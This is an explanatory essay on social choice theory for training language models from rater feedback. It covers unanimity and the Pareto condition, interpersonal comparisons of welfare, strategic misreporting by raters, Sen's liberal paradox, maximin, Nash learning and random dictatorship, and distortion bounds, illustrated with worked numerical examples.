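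This appears to define well-being in terms of judgments about well-being. Adler accepts that his account is circular in this way but denies that this makes it useless. He compares it to defining red objects as those that look red to normal observers, which still gives us a way to find out which objects are red. Greaves and Lederman object that a judgment about who is better off is a belief, not a preference, so Adler's account no longer derives comparisons from preferences alone. This objection may not matter to a developer who only wants evidence about well-being.

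Adler's judges needn't defer to Ana about her own life. A judge who cares about her may value her health more than she does, and so prefer that she have a healthier but less enjoyable life. Adler considers adding a rule that judges must follow each person's self-interested preferences about their own life, but leaves the question open. With this rule, the judges can't agree on a ranking that contradicts what Ana wants for herself. Without it, the Pooling Rule may leave Ana's positions unranked, but it still never reverses her ranking of them, because her own dissent prevents that.

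### Using approximate comparisons

Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, argues that imprecise comparisons between people can still be useful. He assumes we can say of some changes, but not all, that one person would gain more than another. One policy ranks at least as high as another if its total gain is at least as large under every set of utilities that fits these partial comparisons. If which policy has the larger total gain depends on the set we use, the two remain unranked.

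In the car example, changing the response from a to b lowers Ana's utility by 4 units on her scale, and raises Ben's by 10 and Chloe's by 2 on theirs. Suppose that Ben's and Chloe's units are worth the same, and that one of Ana's units is worth between half and twice as much as one of theirs. Ana's loss is then between 2 and 8 of Ben's units, and the others gain 12. The change raises the total at every permitted exchange rate, so b ranks above a, although Ana prefers a. If one of Ana's units could be worth up to four of Ben's, her loss could be as large as 16, and the method wouldn't rank the two responses.

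Pivato calls this the approximate utilitarian ranking. He proves that, under certain conditions, it is the minimal ranking that meets his requirements, meaning that any other ranking that meets them includes all of its comparisons and can only add more. The requirements include treating people alike and ranking one change at least as high as another if it is at least as good for each person.

Under this method, people can also agree on a result while disagreeing about how Ana's gains compare with Ben's. If each judge has a different exchange rate, but all the rates lie between one half and two, they all conclude that b gives the larger total. This requires less than agreement on every comparison of positions. But a judge who counts one of Ana's units as five of Ben's would conclude that b lowers the total, and unanimity would be lost. Someone has to decide whether to include that rate. Pivato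 notes that we can make the ranking more complete by excluding some utilities on ethical grounds, but the exclusion needs its own justification.

### What a label leaves out

These works are about well-being in general, not training data, so applying their definitions to rater labels is an inference. A label records that a rater picked one response over another. If the rater was choosing for themselves, the label is evidence of an ordinary preference. It doesn't rank the rater's position against anyone else's.

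The car example has three people and three responses, which makes nine positions and 36 pairs of positions. Nine of these pairs concern the same person and 27 concern different people. If each person judged every pair, there would be 108 judgments. Their rankings of the responses supply only nine of these, three from each person about their own positions. Collecting more labels of the same kind would make those nine more reliable but wouldn't provide any of the other 99.

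Raters often judge answers to questions that somebody else asked. A rater who picks the response that seems better for that user is expressing something closer to an extended preference, between being the user with one response and being the user with the other. Both options concern the same user, so this preference still doesn't compare one person's gains with another's. But the raters can be unanimous while the user disagrees. If all three raters think that a full page would be better for a user who wants two lines, a reward model can satisfy the Pareto condition for the raters and still go against the user's own preference.

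Some labels involve a comparison between people. A rater may reject a helpful response because it could harm someone other than the user. But the label records only which response the rater picked. The rater could have made the same pick because they thought the harm was larger than the benefit, believed the user had no right to the information, or were following an instruction.

To elicit an extended preference, a developer would have to ask about people as well as responses. For example, the developer might ask, "Would you rather be Ana, with her tastes and her reasons for asking, and get the two-line answer, or be Ben, with his, and get the full page?" The answer compares levels. The question mentions tastes because a rater who imagines Ana's situation but keeps their own tastes is answering a different question. Adler's version would ask which of the two is better off, so the rater would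 be less likely to answer on moral grounds.

Comparing units requires a different question, and Pivato describes how to ask it using lotteries. The developer would ask, "Would you rather have an even chance of being Ana or Ben if both get the two-line answer, or if both get the full page?" Choosing the full page suggests that the rater thinks Ben gains more from it than Ana loses. But a rater who is cautious about risk might choose it just to avoid the chance of being Ben with the two-line answer, if that seems the worst of the four results.

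Raters could answer such questions well only if they knew a lot about Ana and Ben, and a pair of responses doesn't include that information.

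## What does unanimity leave undecided when stakeholders conflict?

Unanimity doesn't settle how to rank two responses when even one person disagrees, and the more people a developer consults, the fewer undisputed pairs remain. Comparing one person's gains with another's could settle the disputed pairs, but ordinary labels don't contain that information. A reward model can therefore meet the Pareto condition and still rank disputed pairs against what most people want.

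### How quickly agreement disappears

Suppose each rater independently prefers response a to response b with probability 0.8, and otherwise prefers b. Five raters then all prefer the same response about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵), and fifty raters about 0.001 percent of the time. These disagreements are real rather than the result of careless labeling, so asking the raters again wouldn't remove them.

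An average can hide near-unanimous agreement on many pairs, though. If 99 percent of people prefer the same response on half the pairs and 61 percent do on the other half, the average is still 80 percent. But fifty raters would be unanimous on about 30 percent of all pairs, nearly all of them from the first half.

For raters with linear rewards, the share of comparisons on which two of them agree depends on the angle φ between their directions, measured in radians. Let x be the difference between two responses' features. If every direction of x is equally likely, the raters agree on a share

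1 − φ/π.

This follows from the geometry of the plane that contains both raters' directions, since any part of x perpendicular to that plane affects neither rater. Within the plane, each rater's preference flips when x crosses the line perpendicular to that rater's direction. These two lines also meet at angle φ. They cut the plane into two opposite wedges of angle φ, where the raters disagree, and two of angle π − φ, where they agree.

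The directions (1, 1) and (−1, 0) from the earlier counterexample are 135 degrees apart, so those two groups agree on a quarter of comparison directions. Two raters at right angles agree on half. Each additional rater at right angles to all the others halves the share again, so ten such raters all agree on about 0.2 percent. If there are two features and three raters' directions are 120 degrees apart, any two raters agree on a third of comparison directions, but all three agree on none.

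Two raters with opposite directions agree on nothing. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that any reward then meets the Pareto condition, even one that gives every response the same score. This remains true if 998 more raters share the first rater's direction, because the second rater still disagrees with all of them.

### One dissenter or one dictator

In the car example, Ana, Ben and Chloe all prefer the full page b to the page with the arithmetic mistake, c. Suppose a fourth rater, Dan, sells cars and likes c best because the mistake makes buying look cheaper. The preference for b over c is then no longer unanimous, so the Pareto condition allows all six rankings, including the two that put c first, though the developer doesn't have to follow Dan. It makes no difference why Dan prefers c or how little he gains from it.

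At the other extreme, copying Ana's ranking still meets the condition, however many other raters there are.

The condition also does not account for how gains are distributed. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking illustrates this with Amartya Sen's example of two people who can split a cake 99 to 1, 50 to 50, or 1 to 99. Each person wants as much cake as possible, so they rank the splits in opposite orders, and every collective ranking meets the condition. Their individual rankings would be the same if the unequal splits were 51 to 49 and 49 to 51.

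Another option gives 98 percent to the first person and 0.5 percent to the second, and throws the rest away. Both people prefer the 99–1 split to this wasteful option. But the first person prefers the wasteful option to an equal split, so a ranking can put it above equal shares and still respect unanimous preferences.

The right decision can also depend on facts that rankings leave out. In the biblical story the essay discusses, two women claim the same child and King Solomon proposes to cut the child in half. Each woman most wants to have the child herself, but the true mother would rather give the child up than let the child die, while the impostor would rather the child die than go to her rival. Both women prefer the impostor getting the child to the child's death, so the Pareto condition rules out killing the child, but it doesn't settle which woman should get the child. Solomon chooses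 the true mother because he can tell from the impostor's ranking what kind of mother she would be.

These are the same as Ana's and Ben's rankings of a, b and c. If Ana and Ben were the only raters, a rule that used only rankings and treated all people alike and all responses alike would have to decide both cases the same way. To award the child to the true mother, it would also have to give Ana her two-line answer, even though Ben's wish for a full page is no reason to count his preferences for less.

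A result may be unfair even when everyone agrees to it. In the essay's example, a father wants to leave everything to his only son, and his daughters wish to respect his decision. The essay argues that a thoughtful observer might still favour a will that gives every child something.

### Who holds the veto

A developer might require unanimity for changes, keeping the chatbot's current behaviour unless everyone prefers an alternative. Everyone then has a veto, but its value depends on the chatbot's initial behaviour.

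Suppose the chatbot gives the short answer a. Ben and Chloe want to switch to b, but Ana blocks them. If it gives b instead, Ben and Chloe block Ana's proposed switch to a. If it starts with c, everyone accepts a move to b, and it stays there. Ana therefore gets her first choice only if the developer happened to start with it.

If a change needs unanimous support, and each of fifty raters independently favours it with probability 0.8, it would go through about once in 70,000 attempts. Whoever chose the original behaviour, usually the developer, has then made nearly all the decisions. The rule also lets someone who gains slightly from the current behaviour block a change that others badly need.

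### Raters who misreport

Disagreement also gives raters a reason to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The paper shows that two existing methods fail this test. One of them learns a reward for each rater and aims for the highest total. In the paper's example, rater 1 has direction (1, 0) and rater 2 has direction (0, 1).

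| Response | Features | Value to rater 1 | Value to rater 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters answer honestly, the method picks a. If rater 1 instead answers as if their direction were (1, −1), response a appears worthless to rater 1, so its total falls to 0.5 and the method picks b. This raises rater 1's true value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers rater 2's from 0.5 to 0.

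Rater 1 preferred b all along, so the lie only exaggerates how much. It also hides agreement, because the raters' reported directions agree on only a quarter of all comparisons, while their true directions agree on half. A bigger lie can make the method reverse a preference that both raters actually hold. If rater 1 reports (1, −2), the method still picks b, but the summed weights become (1, −1). A response with 0.1 more of the first feature and 0.5 more of the second would be better for both raters, yet it scores 0.4 lower. The reward still meets the Pareto condition for the reported preferences, because rater 1 claimed to dislike that response.

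Pooled training creates a similar incentive because it ranks responses by Borda score when comparisons are balanced and scores are free. In an earlier example, three raters rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, so b wins by 7 points to 6. If two of the first three falsely put b last, b drops to 5 points and a wins. Their lie also removes the only unanimous preference, b over c, from the data.

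Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest rater can do almost unlimited damage to the method that adds up rewards. In their worst case, one response is valuable to everyone except the liar, who gains slightly from a second response. The liar gets the second response chosen by pretending to care greatly about a feature that matters to nobody, and the total reward falls almost to zero. The liar has to claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined, so with three or more raters, putting everyone's reward on the same scale would defeat this lie.

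A strategyproof method rules out all such lies, but for any strategyproof method with k raters, there are cases in which the total is at most about 1/k of the best possible. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, any strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance and can produce at least three different winners always follows one fixed voter.

Always choosing Ana's favourite response is strategyproof, because she has no reason to lie and the other raters' labels have no effect. Suppose her favourite is worth 1 to her and nothing to the four other raters, while another response is worth almost 1 to all five. Choosing Ana's favourite then achieves about a fifth of the possible total value. Measuring the loss this way assumes a common unit for everyone's gains, which their labels don't provide.

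Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that is approximately strategyproof when the model can adjust each feature independently. The method estimates each rater's weights and takes the median weight for each feature, with some allowance for estimation error. But medians can reverse unanimous preferences. Suppose three raters have weights (1, −0.1, −0.1), (−0.1, 1, −0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 1). Each would gain 0.8 if all three features rose by one unit. The median weight on every feature is −0.1, so the method lowers all three features and makes everyone worse off.

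The paper claims that the method approaches the best total as the numbers of raters and labels grow. Its proof assumes that medians are close to averages when there are many raters. This assumption fails for lopsided weights like these, even with thousands of raters split equally among the three types.

### Sen's conflict between unanimity and liberty

Unanimity can also conflict with letting people make their own choices. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can always respect both.

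| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude finds the book indecent, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even happier if Prude had to. Suppose each may decide whether to read it.

1. Prude would rather leave it unread, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
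2. Lewd would rather read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto condition requires that order.

Together, the three requirements rank the options in a cycle. If we respect both people's choices about their own reading, Lewd gets the book, although both would rather Prude had it. Sen's theorem assumes only that the rule works for all combinations of preferences, meets the Pareto condition, and lets at least two people each decide the ranking of at least one pair of options. Unlike Arrow's theorem, it doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives.

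Raters often compare answers written for somebody else, so pooled feedback commonly includes preferences about what others read. A developer who lets users decide how explicit their own stories are could therefore produce a result that every user likes less than some alternative.

Sen concluded that the Pareto condition shouldn't apply everywhere, but another option is to limit individuals' rights to decide. *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem* (Saari and Petron, 2006) considers letting a person decide only when the choice imposes no "strong negative externalities", meaning serious harm to others. Lewd's right to read the book then depends on whether Prude's disgust counts as serious harm.

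A developer could also ignore preferences that interfere in other people's lives, but the Institute for New Economic Thinking's essay points out that rankings alone can't identify such preferences. It raises the questions of whether a painting's owner should be free to destroy it and how the loss to art lovers differs from Prude's disgust. Another suggestion is for Prude and Lewd to agree that Prude will read the book if Lewd doesn't, which both prefer. Two people might manage this, but a chatbot's users can hardly all negotiate with one another.

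Other critics, including the philosopher Robert Nozick and Sugden (1985) in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, reject Sen's idea of liberty. Nozick held that rights limit which outcomes a group may choose from, rather than determine how it should rank them. A developer could apply this by letting Ana set her answers to two lines and Ben set his to a page, with the reward model ranking only responses of the chosen length. This settles their dispute without comparing their gains, as long as an answer's length matters only to its reader. Nozick's approach doesn't help Prude and Lewd, because Lewd still reads the book, and both would prefer that Prude read it.

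### People who supply no ratings

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population whose preferences the model should follow. If they don't, the raters may all prefer an option that some of the people affected oppose.

Suppose the raters are only some of the stakeholders. Any preference that all stakeholders share is then shared by all the raters, so a reward model that meets the condition for the raters also meets it for the stakeholders. But the raters may also agree on pairs where the other stakeholders disagree with them.

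For example, a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter pressing a tenant to move out. Five raters imagine being the landlord, and all prefer the most forceful draft. The tenant would prefer the mildest one but hasn't rated the drafts. If the developer makes the raters' preference a constraint, the forceful draft must score highest, however much it harms the tenant. Hiring more raters who also think only of the landlord wouldn't reveal the tenant's objection.

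If a developer consulted everyone, almost no preference would be unanimous, because the Pareto condition applies only when every person prefers a to b, and most people in the world don't care how long Ana's answer is. The developer could use a stronger version that ranks a above b when someone prefers a and nobody prefers b, but it would still not apply if even one person preferred b. Before using either version, the developer has to decide whose objections count, which unanimity can't settle.

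### Would written principles do better than raters?

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the Pareto condition is "more realistic and salient" when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They model each principle as a direction in the embedding, following the hypothesis that some concepts correspond to such directions.

The angle formula supports them when the list of principles is short. Two principles at right angles agree on half of all comparison directions, three agree on a quarter, and ten would agree on only 0.2 percent, so a long list of independent principles loses the advantage. Principles that often oppose each other agree on even fewer directions.

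Some of the earlier objections also don't apply to principles. Principles have no welfare, so putting harmlessness ahead of helpfulness doesn't hurt either one, and the developer doesn't have to decide how to share gains between them. They also have no interests to advance by misreporting, although the person or model applying a principle can still misjudge a response. A response that is better according to every principle is better in every way the developer has listed, so giving it a lower score is hard to justify.

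When principles conflict, the developer still needs to weight them. A simple majority vote among the principles would be a poor substitute, because a response that is slightly more helpful, slightly more honest and much more harmful would win by two to one.

The weights can also depend on how the developer words the list. Suppose helpfulness has direction (1, 0), harmlessness has direction (0, 1), and each has weight 1/2. A response that is 1 unit more helpful and 0.6 units less harmless than another scores 0.2 higher. If the developer splits harmlessness into two rules with the same direction and weights all three rules equally, helpfulness gets 1/3 of the weight and harmlessness gets 2/3, so the same response scores about 0.07 lower. Splitting the rule doesn't affect which preferences are unanimous, so the Pareto condition can't show which list is better.

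People can also disagree about what a single principle means. If Ana finds a two-line answer more helpful than a page-long one and Ben finds the opposite, someone has to decide what "helpful" means before the principle can rank the two answers.

People also gain or lose depending on the weights. If the developer gives harmlessness more weight, the chatbot may refuse more often to explain how to open a lock. That hurts people who are locked out of their homes and may protect others from burglary. To choose the weight based on its effects on people, the developer has to decide how much harm to the first group is acceptable to protect the second.

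## Which rules settle conflicts, and do they compare people after all?

A developer can settle conflicts by adding up people's gains or by helping whoever is worst off, and both rules require comparing people directly. Other rules multiply people's gains, count votes, draw responses at random or give each user a different answer. These don't need a comparison between people as an input, but most rely instead on a convention, such as an agreed zero point or an equal chance for everyone's favourite.

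### Adding, multiplying and helping the worst off

Suppose a developer is choosing between three policies for a chatbot that affects everyone. Two groups of equal size value the policies as follows.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Lowest value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| y | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| z | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The sum picks x. Maximin, which maximizes the lowest value, picks y. The product, which economists call Nash welfare, also picks y.

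If group 2's scale and zero point are arbitrary, as Ana's and Ben's were in the car example, changing them can change the winner.

| Change to group 2's numbers | Sum | Maximin | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | y | y |
| Multiply by 10 | z | x | y |
| Add 10 | x | x | x |

Multiplying group 2's numbers by 10 makes its gains look larger, so the sum switches to z. It also makes group 2 look better off, so maximin now favors group 1 and switches to x. The product still picks y, because all three products grow by the same factor.

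The product compares proportional changes. Moving from x to y cuts group 1's value to two fifths and multiplies group 2's by four. These proportions depend on where zero is, but not on the units. If we add 10 to group 2's numbers, the same move raises its value only from 11 to 14, and x wins. A developer using the product therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each group, such as having no chatbot at all. Every value must also be positive. If one policy leaves both groups at −10 and another leaves both at −1, the products are 100 and 1, so the rule picks the policy that both groups like less.

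In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) mention a version, based on Nash's theory of bargaining, that subtracts each person's lowest value before multiplying. In the original example, x and z then score zero because each is one group's worst policy, and y wins with 3 × 3 = 9. Anyone's choice of scale or zero point doesn't affect the winner, but the list of policies does. Suppose the developer adds a policy w, which group 1 values at 0 and group 2 at −20. Although both groups like w least, adding it changes the products to 210 for x, 96 for y and 29 for z, so x wins instead of y.

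### Choosing a common scale

Another approach is to put both groups' values on a common scale and then add them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* lists two standard ways of doing this in research on voting. One gives each person's values the same range from worst to best, as Peitler and Schlag's rule does, and the other makes each person's values add up to 1. A developer could also subtract the mean from each group's values and divide by their standard deviation, so that all groups' values are equally spread out.

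| What the groups have in common | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | x and z tie |
| Total | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.71 | x |
| Spread | 0.23 | −0.47 | 0.24 | z |

Multiplying group 2's original numbers by 10 changes nothing in this table. The developer has removed the arbitrary units, but the choice of method now decides between x and z. The groups' preferences don't show which method is right. Giving everyone the same range, for example, may be fair, but it is a convention for comparing people.

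### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to groups of raters. The developer doesn't need to know in advance who belongs to which group, but must choose the number of groups and record who made each pick.

1. Start with one reward model for each group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's picks.
3. Refit each reward model to its own raters' picks, and repeat the assignment until the groups settle.
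4. Find the group whose average reward from the language model is lowest, and train the language model to raise that group's reward. Repeat, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

If every group's reward model gives one language model a higher average reward than another, the first model's lowest group average is also higher, so maximin ranks it above the second. But each reward model is learned from the pooled choices of its group's members, and this pooling can still reverse a unanimous preference.

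Choosing the worst-off group in the fourth step requires comparing levels between groups, which the raters' picks don't support. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between a group's scores. Adding 20 to all of one group's scores would leave every prediction about its picks unchanged, yet the group would probably stop counting as the worst off. A developer could set the zero point by assuming that all groups are equally satisfied with the starting model, but that adds an assumption about how people compare.

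Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a language model trained on one pooled reward serves each group worse than a model trained for that group alone. The guaranteed shortfall is larger for groups that are small or have unusual preferences. They call this an impossibility result, but when groups want different models, any single model, including one trained with maximin, must fall short for at least one of them.

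In a small experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. Eighty percent of the simulated preferences favoured positive reviews and 20 percent favoured short ones. Training on one pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were positive and short. A single review could satisfy both preferences, so this was an easier case than a direct conflict over length.

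A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 replacing human raters. When two groups supplied equal numbers of raters, a single reward model correctly predicted 67 percent of one group's preferences and 70 percent of the other's. When the first group had ten times as many raters, the reward model predicted 72 percent of its preferences but only 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than chance. With two groups of equal size, the clustering step placed every simulated user correctly after four rounds.

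GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's preferences. The maximin model won 57.5 percent of comparisons for one group and 60 percent for the other, while a model trained on the ten-to-one mixture won 55.1 and 45.1 percent. Since the maximin method seems to have learned from an even split, the fairer comparison is with a model trained using a single reward learned from even data, which won 56 and 52 percent. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

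### Combining rewards before or after averaging

Park and colleagues propose a family of rules between the average and the minimum. If N people give a response the rewards r₁, …, r_N, its combined reward is

(1/α) · log((exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αr_N))/N),

for any α other than zero. As α approaches zero, this becomes the average. As α becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest reward. In the example with x, y and z, α = −0.1 picks x and α = −0.2 picks y.

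For any finite α, a response that everyone prefers has a higher combined reward, so the rule meets the Pareto condition. Park and colleagues also list translation independence among its properties, meaning that shifting the rewards doesn't change the choice. This holds if everyone's rewards shift by the same amount, but if only group 2's rewards rise by 10, the rule with α = −1 switches from y to x. The rule therefore requires comparing both the levels and the units of different people's rewards, except at α = 0, where it requires comparing only the units.

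The rule can also violate unanimous preferences about a chatbot's overall behaviour. Suppose the chatbot may follow different policies in different conversations, and people care about the average value of those policies to them. An even mix of x and z is then worth 5.5 to group 1 and 5 to group 2, while always following y is worth 4 to each, so both groups prefer the mix. Park and colleagues combine people's rewards for each response and then maximise the average of the combined rewards. With a very negative α, the combined rewards are about 1 for x, 4 for y and 1 for z, so training would make the chatbot follow y every time. Harsanyi's theorem implies that every rule in the family except the average has this problem for some sets of rewards.

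Chakraborty and colleagues instead average each group's rewards over all responses and then take the lowest average. Without a penalty for drifting, their method would use x in about 47 percent of conversations and z in the rest, giving each group an average reward of about 5.2. The method would respect the groups' shared preference for mixing.

Learning individual rewards takes many comparisons from each person. Park and colleagues first use everyone's data to reduce a long list of features to k shared ones, and then estimate k weights for each person. Their bound on how far the resulting model falls short includes a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons from everyone. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce this term, because each person's weights have to be estimated from that person's own choices.

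Another option is to ask raters for probabilities. Suppose one rater gives responses a and b probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while everyone else gives them 0.2 and 0.8. A rule that takes the lowest probability for each response gets 0.2 and 0.4, which become one third and two thirds when scaled to add up to 1. If the first rater exaggerates and reports 13/15 for a and 2/15 for b, the scaled result is exactly that rater's true 0.6 and 0.4, however many other raters there are.

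Park and colleagues propose charging raters for the effect of their reports on others, so that each rater does best by answering honestly. Their method assumes that the same charge makes up for the same distance between the result and a rater's own opinion for every rater. It therefore compares units between people, with money as the common unit.

### Looking for a model that no rival beats

Nash learning from human feedback avoids utilities by comparing responses directly. A developer trains a language model so that, on average, at least half the raters prefer its responses to those of any rival model. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show that this amounts to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In symbols, the developer looks for probabilities π that maximise

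min over π′ of Σₐ Σ_b π(a) · p(a, b) · π′(b),

where p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b, and π′ is the rival's set of probabilities. Ties count as half a vote for each response. If one response beats every other by a majority, the model always produces it. If three responses form a cycle with equal majorities, the model produces each a third of the time.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. They first simulated a group in which three fifths of people ranked blue first, then red, then green, and the rest ranked red first, then green, then blue. This is the same pattern as in the earlier example, where adding a third response let b overtake a. After training on 2,048 comparisons, the model answered "red" almost every time with ordinary RLHF and "blue" with the Nash method. When the researchers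 left out green, it answered "blue" with both methods. When the rankings formed a cycle, the model settled on one colour with RLHF and gave each colour about a third of the time with the Nash method. The test confirms the theory in a very simple setting, with one prompt and three one-word answers.

The rule respects unanimous preferences. Suppose everyone prefers a to b. Then a does at least as well as b against every other response, and always beats b. If the model sometimes produced b, a rival that produced a on those occasions would beat it more than half the time. So the ideal model never produces b. If training penalizes drifting from the starting model, the model can still produce b, but training increases a's probability by a larger factor than b's. This assumes that the developer knows the true shares p(a, b). In practice, a trained model estimates them, and its errors could hide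 a unanimous preference.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a theorem by Brandl and Brandt (2020) that maximal lotteries are the only random voting rule to meet versions of Arrow's conditions. One consequence is that removing a response the model never produces doesn't change the result. Removing one it sometimes produces can still have a large effect. For example, in a cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the model produces a and b equally often, but if we remove c, it always produces a.

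The rule can also lower a response's probability when that response gains support. Suppose two of five raters rank the responses a, b, c, and the other three rank them b, c, a; c, a, b; and c, b, a. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by 3 to 2, and each response gets a third of the probability. If the last rater moves a above b, a beats b by 4 to 1, but a's probability falls to 20 percent while c's rises to 60 percent. The larger margin over b favors producing a more often, but c beats a, so the balance shifts to c.

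In the example with x, y and z, group 1 ranks the policies in the opposite order to group 2. If the groups are equally large, every pair of policies ties, and the rule allows any mixture. If group 1 has 51 percent of the people, the model always uses x, even if group 2's values really are ten times larger in a common unit. The average value would then be 10 under x and about 45 under z. The rule avoids comparing gains between people, but it also ignores the size of those gains.

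### Giving each group a proportional share

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to giving a small majority complete control. If slightly more than half of the raters prefer one of two responses, both RLHF without a drift penalty and Nash learning produce that response every time. In RLHF, pushing less strongly towards high scores reduces this effect, as in the earlier example of a two-to-one split.

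A simple proportional rule, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, picks a rater at random and produces that rater's favourite response. If 60 percent of raters rank x first and 40 percent rank z first, it produces x 60 percent of the time and z 40 percent of the time. It doesn't require comparing people's utilities, and it gives each person the same chance of deciding.

Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to apply this rule. Suppose half the raters rank three responses a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly, and b is nobody's favourite. Every pair also splits evenly if half the raters rank them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b, but then b is the favourite of half. A developer who sees only pooled comparisons can't tell these populations apart.

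Kim and colleagues instead work out which shares of first choices are compatible with the data and build the language model's probabilities from those. The share of raters who rank a response first can't exceed the share who prefer it to any particular rival, so if everyone prefers a to b, no one can rank b first.

They prove that their method meets the Pareto condition and never makes a response less likely because raters moved it up. It also meets two new conditions. First, each response's probability must be at least some positive fraction of the share of raters who rank it first, though this fraction can depend on everyone's rankings. Second, if raters who share a favourite misreport their other preferences, they can't raise that favourite's probability above

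γ₁w + γ₂,

where w is the group's true share of the population, γ₁ is positive, and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. With γ₁ = 1, a group with 10 percent of the raters can get its favourite at most 10 percent of the time. With γ₁ = 0.5, the limit is 55 percent, which is much less protection. According to Kim and colleagues, random dictatorship meets all four conditions, while neither Borda nor maximal lotteries meets either of the new ones. Their method also has a setting that trades proportionality for a greater chance of producing a response that beats every other by a majority. They tested it on recommendation tasks and on language models.

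Proportionality in this sense depends only on first choices. Suppose group 1 values x, y and z at 10, 9 and 1, and group 2 values them at 1, 8 and 9. Random dictatorship uses x half the time and z half the time, so the groups' average values are 5.5 and 5. Both would much rather have y every time. Although random dictatorship never picks a policy that everyone likes less than another, it can still produce a mixture that everyone likes less than a single policy.

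### How much average welfare do comparisons lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures these methods by a utilitarian standard. Each user's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and users choose between responses with Bradley–Terry noise. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any model could give divided by the average utility the method's model gives, in the worst case over all user populations. A distortion of 2 means the method's model can give as little as half the highest possible average utility.

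The results depend on how reliably users pick what they prefer. Let B be the log-odds that a user picks a response worth 1 to them over a response worth 0. With B = 5, such a user picks the better response 99.3 percent of the time. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(B/2) · (1 + exp(−B))/(1 − exp(−B)),

which is about 2.5 when B = 5. So for some populations, no method can get more than about 40 percent of the best average utility, even with unlimited users.

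An example shows where this number comes from. Suppose 1 percent of users value response a at 1 and response b at 0, while the other 99 percent value a at 0 and b at 0.004. With B = 5, users in the larger group barely prefer b and pick it about 50.5 percent of the time, while the smaller group nearly always picks a. Overall, the picks split evenly, although a gives about 2.5 times the average utility of b. If there are many other responses like b, every pair splits evenly, and a method can only guess which response is a.

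The table gives the bounds for large B.

| Method | No limit on drifting from the starting model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at least about B, and at most of order B² | can grow exponentially with B |
| Nash learning | about B/2 | about B/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least about B/2 | at least about B/2 |

Nash learning has the best possible worst case by this standard, whichever starting model the developer uses. With a limit, RLHF's distortion can be infinite even for a fixed B if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently. Collecting more comparisons per user doesn't lower the bound for either method. These are worst-case results, so they don't show which method would do better on typical feedback.

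The noise helps because users who always pick what they prefer reveal nothing about how much they care, and the loss then grows with the number of responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment* notes that the best randomized rules then have a distortion at least on the order of the square root of that number, even if everyone's utilities have been put on a common scale in one of the ways described above.

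The standard used to judge RLHF and Nash learning compares people's utilities, although neither method does. It assumes that a utility of 1 is the same amount of welfare for everyone, and that B is the same for everyone. In the example, a developer who scaled everyone's utilities to the same range from worst to best would count the larger group's 0.004 as 1, making response b better by 99 to 1. The standard counts these users' preference as tiny because their picks are nearly random, but they might instead be careless. The bounds therefore support Nash learning only for someone who accepts this comparison and wants to maximise average utility.

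A high average can also leave some groups with very little. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) is part of newer work on guarantees for separate groups.

### Giving each user a different answer

Many conflicts between raters exist only because one model has to serve everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that developers should stop looking for an average user. If 60 percent of people like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, a pooled reward will favour directness, and the second group will get worse answers every time. A personalised chatbot could give each group the kind of answer it prefers.

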